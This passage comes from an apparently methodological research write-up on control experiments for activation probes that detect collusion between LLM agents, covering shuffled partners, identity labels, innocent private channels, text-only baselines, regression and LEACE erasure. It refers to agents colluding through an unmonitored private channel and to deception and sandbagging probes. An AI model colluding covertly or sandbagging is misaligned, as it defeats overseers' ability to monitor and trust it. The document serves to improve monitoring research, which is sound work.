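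Shared timing can also produce synchrony. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* reports simulations in which shuffling what people saw, while keeping the timing constant, barely reduced synchrony. Synchrony may therefore fall after pairs are shuffled only because events no longer line up in time. Agents have no shared clock, but their messages can fall at different positions in the context, which could have a similar effect.

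Researchers can build pseudo-pairs of models by pairing one agent's recorded activations with those of an agent from another run. Each recording stays coherent, so this adds no surprisal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could check whether their map between two agents explains more variance for real pairs than for pseudo-pairs. Even a clear difference would not establish an effect of interaction, because two agents in one conversation have also read the same words. To measure how much synchrony shared reading alone produces, researchers could have two more copies of the model read the transcript without taking part in the conversation.

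### The same messages from a different partner

In Metzgar's experiment, changing the partner's label also changed how the models wrote. Researchers can prevent this by running a model on two copies of a saved conversation that differ only in whether the instructions say "a human" or "an AI". The messages are identical in both copies, so any difference in activations comes from the label.

Lorè and colleagues did something similar with 38,400 saved decisions. They changed the current message or the name attached to it and measured expected switching, the chance that a model would choose different actions in two successive rounds. If the model chooses action A with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next, its expected switching is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$.

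The table shows how much each message reduced expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that expected switching increased.

| Message and label | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, labelled as the partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the reader's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
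| Reader's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reader's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Filler text, no partner label | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Filler text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, changing only the label on the partner's message changed the message's effect by 8.6 points. Qwen's own message had as much effect as the partner's when it was labeled as the partner's, so the effect did not require text written by the partner. However, the two players seem to have been copies of one model in the same game, so they may have written similar messages.

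This comparison measured action probabilities, not activations in earlier layers, but researchers could record activations from the same inputs. They would still need to check the label's tokens, which differ between the versions. A label can also clash with the text. For example, a message in a typical chatbot style may be less predictable to the model when it is labeled as coming from a person.

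### A private but innocent conversation

In NARCBench, the colluders communicate through what Rose and colleagues describe as an unmonitored private channel, and the control runs have no such conversation. A fairer control would give two honest agents a private conversation of the same length about something harmless, such as which documents each will read first. It would also give them extra instructions as long as the colluders'.

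Testing honest pairs that have their own private conversation would help to interpret methods that look for pairs of agents. Molinari and Bettineschi found that in 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared a collusion-related concept that neither honest agent held. In control runs, a pair shared such a concept that the other agents lacked in only 4 of 50. If honest pairs with a private conversation stood out in J-PACT nearly as often as colluding pairs, the method would be detecting shared private text rather than collusion.

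The topic of the innocent conversation affects what this control can test. If the honest agents discuss lunch, they have no reason to use the conversation in the meeting. If they discuss the case, they may coordinate their arguments in good faith, which makes the comparison with collusion closer. Running both versions would separate the effect of private text from the effect of coordination. The version about the case would then differ from collusion mainly in lacking secrecy and bad intent.

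This control can remove too much. Colluding usually involves a private agreement, so the effect of having had one is arguably part of the effect of colluding.

A related control addresses changes over rounds. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups of eight agents that interact for 30 rounds. In the control, each agent instead takes three private writing turns and stores one memory per round, with no partner, messages or feedback. An activation study could use this design to check whether a trend arises only because agents accumulate their own text. But the paper counts the history and memory created by interaction as part of how interaction has its effect, so this comparison may also subtract some of that effect.

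### Transcripts that another model wrote

Giving a saved conversation to a different model changes how well the reading model predicts the text. The generator's entropy stays the same, but the divergence between the two models' predictions usually grows, which raises the reading model's perplexity.

A pattern that persists when the transcript is in another model's words does not depend on a model reading its own writing. J-PACT passed this test on NARCBench's core tier. However, the turns attributed to the reader are then also in another model's words. The fit could also worsen more in one condition than in the other, which would change $\Delta$ and might create a difference or hide one.

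A clearer test is to have two models each read their own transcripts and the other's. Suppose the gap between collusion and control is 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations when the models read their own transcripts, and 0.6 and 0.5 when they read each other's. The average gap is then 0.4 larger for a model's own text. Neither a more sensitive reader nor a more distinctive generator can explain this difference on its own, because each average includes each model once as reader and once as generator.

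The fit between text and reader also matters when researchers train a probe. For eight behaviours, Kirch and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on a model's own responses with probes trained on synthetic responses and responses by other models. They found that the source of the responses could matter considerably, but how much varied by behaviour. They predict that probes for deception and for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) may fail on a model's own behaviour if their training data came from elsewhere.

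Changing the subject matter reduced performance even more than changing the source. Kirch and colleagues conclude that another model's responses from the right domain make better training data than the model's own responses from a different domain. A collusion probe may therefore fail on a new task because the subject changed, the source changed, or both. Testing one change at a time would help to separate these causes.

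### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the condition from surface properties of the text, without activations. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.70 and a probe has 0.95 on the same held-out runs, the activations contain information that the surface properties given to the baseline do not. If both reach 0.95, the comparison cannot show whether the probe uses those properties or something correlated with them.

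*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this check to a common test set for evaluation awareness, which contains 400 prompts labelled as either testing or ordinary use. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with about 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice" predicted testing, and words such as "write" and "message" predicted ordinary use. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so matching these prompts on length would have left most of the difference in place.

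Noël warns against concluding that the word counter is better than the probes. The word counter was trained on labelled prompts from the test set, while the probes were trained on separate data. For a fair comparison, both would need to be trained on the same runs and tested on the same new runs.

The baseline is easy to run because it needs only the saved text. NARCBench's transcripts and some of its activations are public, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reproduces the core AUROC of 1.00 from the released Qwen3-32B activations. A perfect score leaves no room for a probe to beat the baseline, so the transfer tier may be more informative. On that tier, the best method for each released model reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 when the task families were pooled.

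### Regression on surface properties

Regression estimates how much a score changes with each surface property and subtracts the predicted part. For a single property $Z$ with average $\bar Z$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde S = S - \hat\beta\,(Z - \bar Z).$$

If the conditions differ by 1.5 standard deviations in score and by 1.2 in predictability, and $\hat\beta$ is 0.5, the adjusted difference is $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.9$.

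Researchers should estimate $\hat\beta$ on separate data, such as honest runs left out of the final comparison. If they fit many properties to a few dozen runs and adjust the same runs, the regression can fit chance variation and remove part of a real effect. Fitting all conditions together without a condition term can also remove part of the effect, as in the earlier example of a pooled correlation. Paired rewriting is another way to estimate $\hat\beta$.

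If predictability is measured imperfectly, adjusting for it removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example with no interaction effect, a correlation of 0.8 and a difference of 1.5 standard deviations in predictability produced a gap of 1.2. If only 70% of the variance in the measured values reflects true predictability, the estimated slope falls from 0.8 to 0.56. The adjustment then removes 0.84 and leaves a gap of 0.36, which is enough for an AUROC of about 0.63.

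Regression can also use unmatched messages, but only by assuming that the same relationship holds outside the range where the conditions overlap. If all control messages have fewer than 100 tokens and all collusion messages have more than 200, no data can test that assumption.

### Removing a style direction

Another option is to edit the activations so that linear classifiers cannot detect a chosen property. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which does this while changing the vectors as little as possible. Its central result is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. Convex losses are the kind of error measure that researchers usually minimise in training.

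For a property with two values, such as messages with and without bullet points, the edit is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the general formula uses a pseudoinverse.) The fraction measures how far a vector leans towards one group, and the edit moves the vector back by that amount along $d$.

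In a simple example, each activation has two uncorrelated numbers, which average (2, 1) for bulleted messages and (0, 1) for plain ones. The edit sets the first number to 1 in every message and leaves the second unchanged, so a bulleted message at (2.6, 0.3) moves to (1, 0.3). The same method can handle a continuous property, such as length, by making its covariance with every number in the activation zero.

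The guarantee does not cover information that only a nonlinear classifier can use. For example, LEACE would not remove the extra scatter in averages over short messages, which a classifier that measures distance from the centre could detect.

Even with this guarantee, a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose four bulleted messages score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four plain ones all score 0. Both groups average zero, but a bulleted message outscores a plain one in 12 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. After removing a direction, researchers should measure how well they can still detect the style from the remaining activations. They should use new messages for this, since the averages will match exactly only in the data used to fit the edit.

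The method can also remove the effect under study. If 90% of bulleted messages but only 10% of plain ones come from colluders, $d$ contains the style difference plus 80% of the difference collusion makes. Estimating $d$ from honest runs only avoids this. Even then, the edit removes any part of the collusion effect that lies along the style direction.

Editing saved activations is a safer way to keep the text fixed than editing a model while it runs. Each time a model chose an action, Lorè and colleagues removed a direction that separated cooperative from self-interested messages. At layer 22 of Qwen, the rate at which the model switched actions rose from 6% to 70%. The changed actions then entered the history that the model read in later rounds, so the text changed too. The researchers did not compare this with removing random directions, so they don't claim that the effect is specific to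 the direction they chose.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

A probe can also depend on the wording of the instructions that define the conditions. Noël wrote six prompts that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use, then placed the same task text inside each. Subtracting the average activations for each pair of evaluation and ordinary-use prompts gave 36 directions per model.

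Two directions from the same pair of prompts but different task items had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine of only 0.37, although all of them were meant to represent evaluation awareness. Using only the last token gave a similar result, so averaging over the words of the prompt does not explain it.

The choice of prompts could reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for estimating a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

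More test items would hardly help. Noël estimated the share of variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between the models. It was 0.018 with one pair of prompts, and would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts. These estimates come from a small set of models and from prompts he designed to vary, so the exact values may not apply elsewhere.

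He also proposes a stricter control than random directions. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of item $i$, a direction without the intended meaning is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly 1 or −1. The flips scramble which version counts as evaluation but keep the same prompts and procedure. For one earlier study's directions, such controls reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Part of the reason is that the score uses the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

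A collusion study could apply the same checks by writing several versions of the colluders' and the honest agents' instructions and combining them within each scenario. NARCBench's varied scenarios provide part of this control, but its colluders always have instructions to work in secret.

### Choosing between the controls

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it can wrongly remove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
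| Shuffled partner | Generator, role, round and typical style | Effects that need a coherent conversation | Several runs per scenario and a new pass through the reader |
| Pseudo-pairs of recordings | Each agent's own recorded activations | Alignment in timing or position | Several runs per scenario, but no new passes |
| Identity label | Every message | Effects of how a partner's identity changes the conversation | One new pass per label |
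| Innocent private channel | Amount of private text and extra instructions | The effect of having a private agreement | New runs in the control condition |
| Replay to another model | The transcript | Effects that need the model's own writing | New passes and a second model |
| Text-only baseline | Nothing, since it only measures what the text reveals | Nothing directly, but a high score can lead researchers to dismiss a real effect | Very low |
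| Regression | The measured properties, by calculation | Effects that act through those properties | Low, plus separate data for fitting |
| LEACE | The average activation for each style | Effects along the same direction | Low, plus texts with style labels |
| Several prompt wordings | The task text | Effects that only one wording produces | One set of runs or passes per combination |

The text-only baseline is sensible to run first, because its result affects which experiment is worth running next. If length and formatting barely distinguish the conditions, the private conversation and the instructions are more urgent concerns, and only new runs can address them. If the baseline identifies nearly every collusion run from the text alone, swapped messages and regression are more useful.

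Some controls work better together, such as swapping messages and measuring surprisal. Researchers can record the reader's surprisal for each original and replacement message, then use a slope relating surprisal to score, fitted on separate data, to estimate how much the extra surprisal would change the score. In the earlier example, an estimate close to 1.1 would support the explanation that incoherence caused the fall shared by both conditions.
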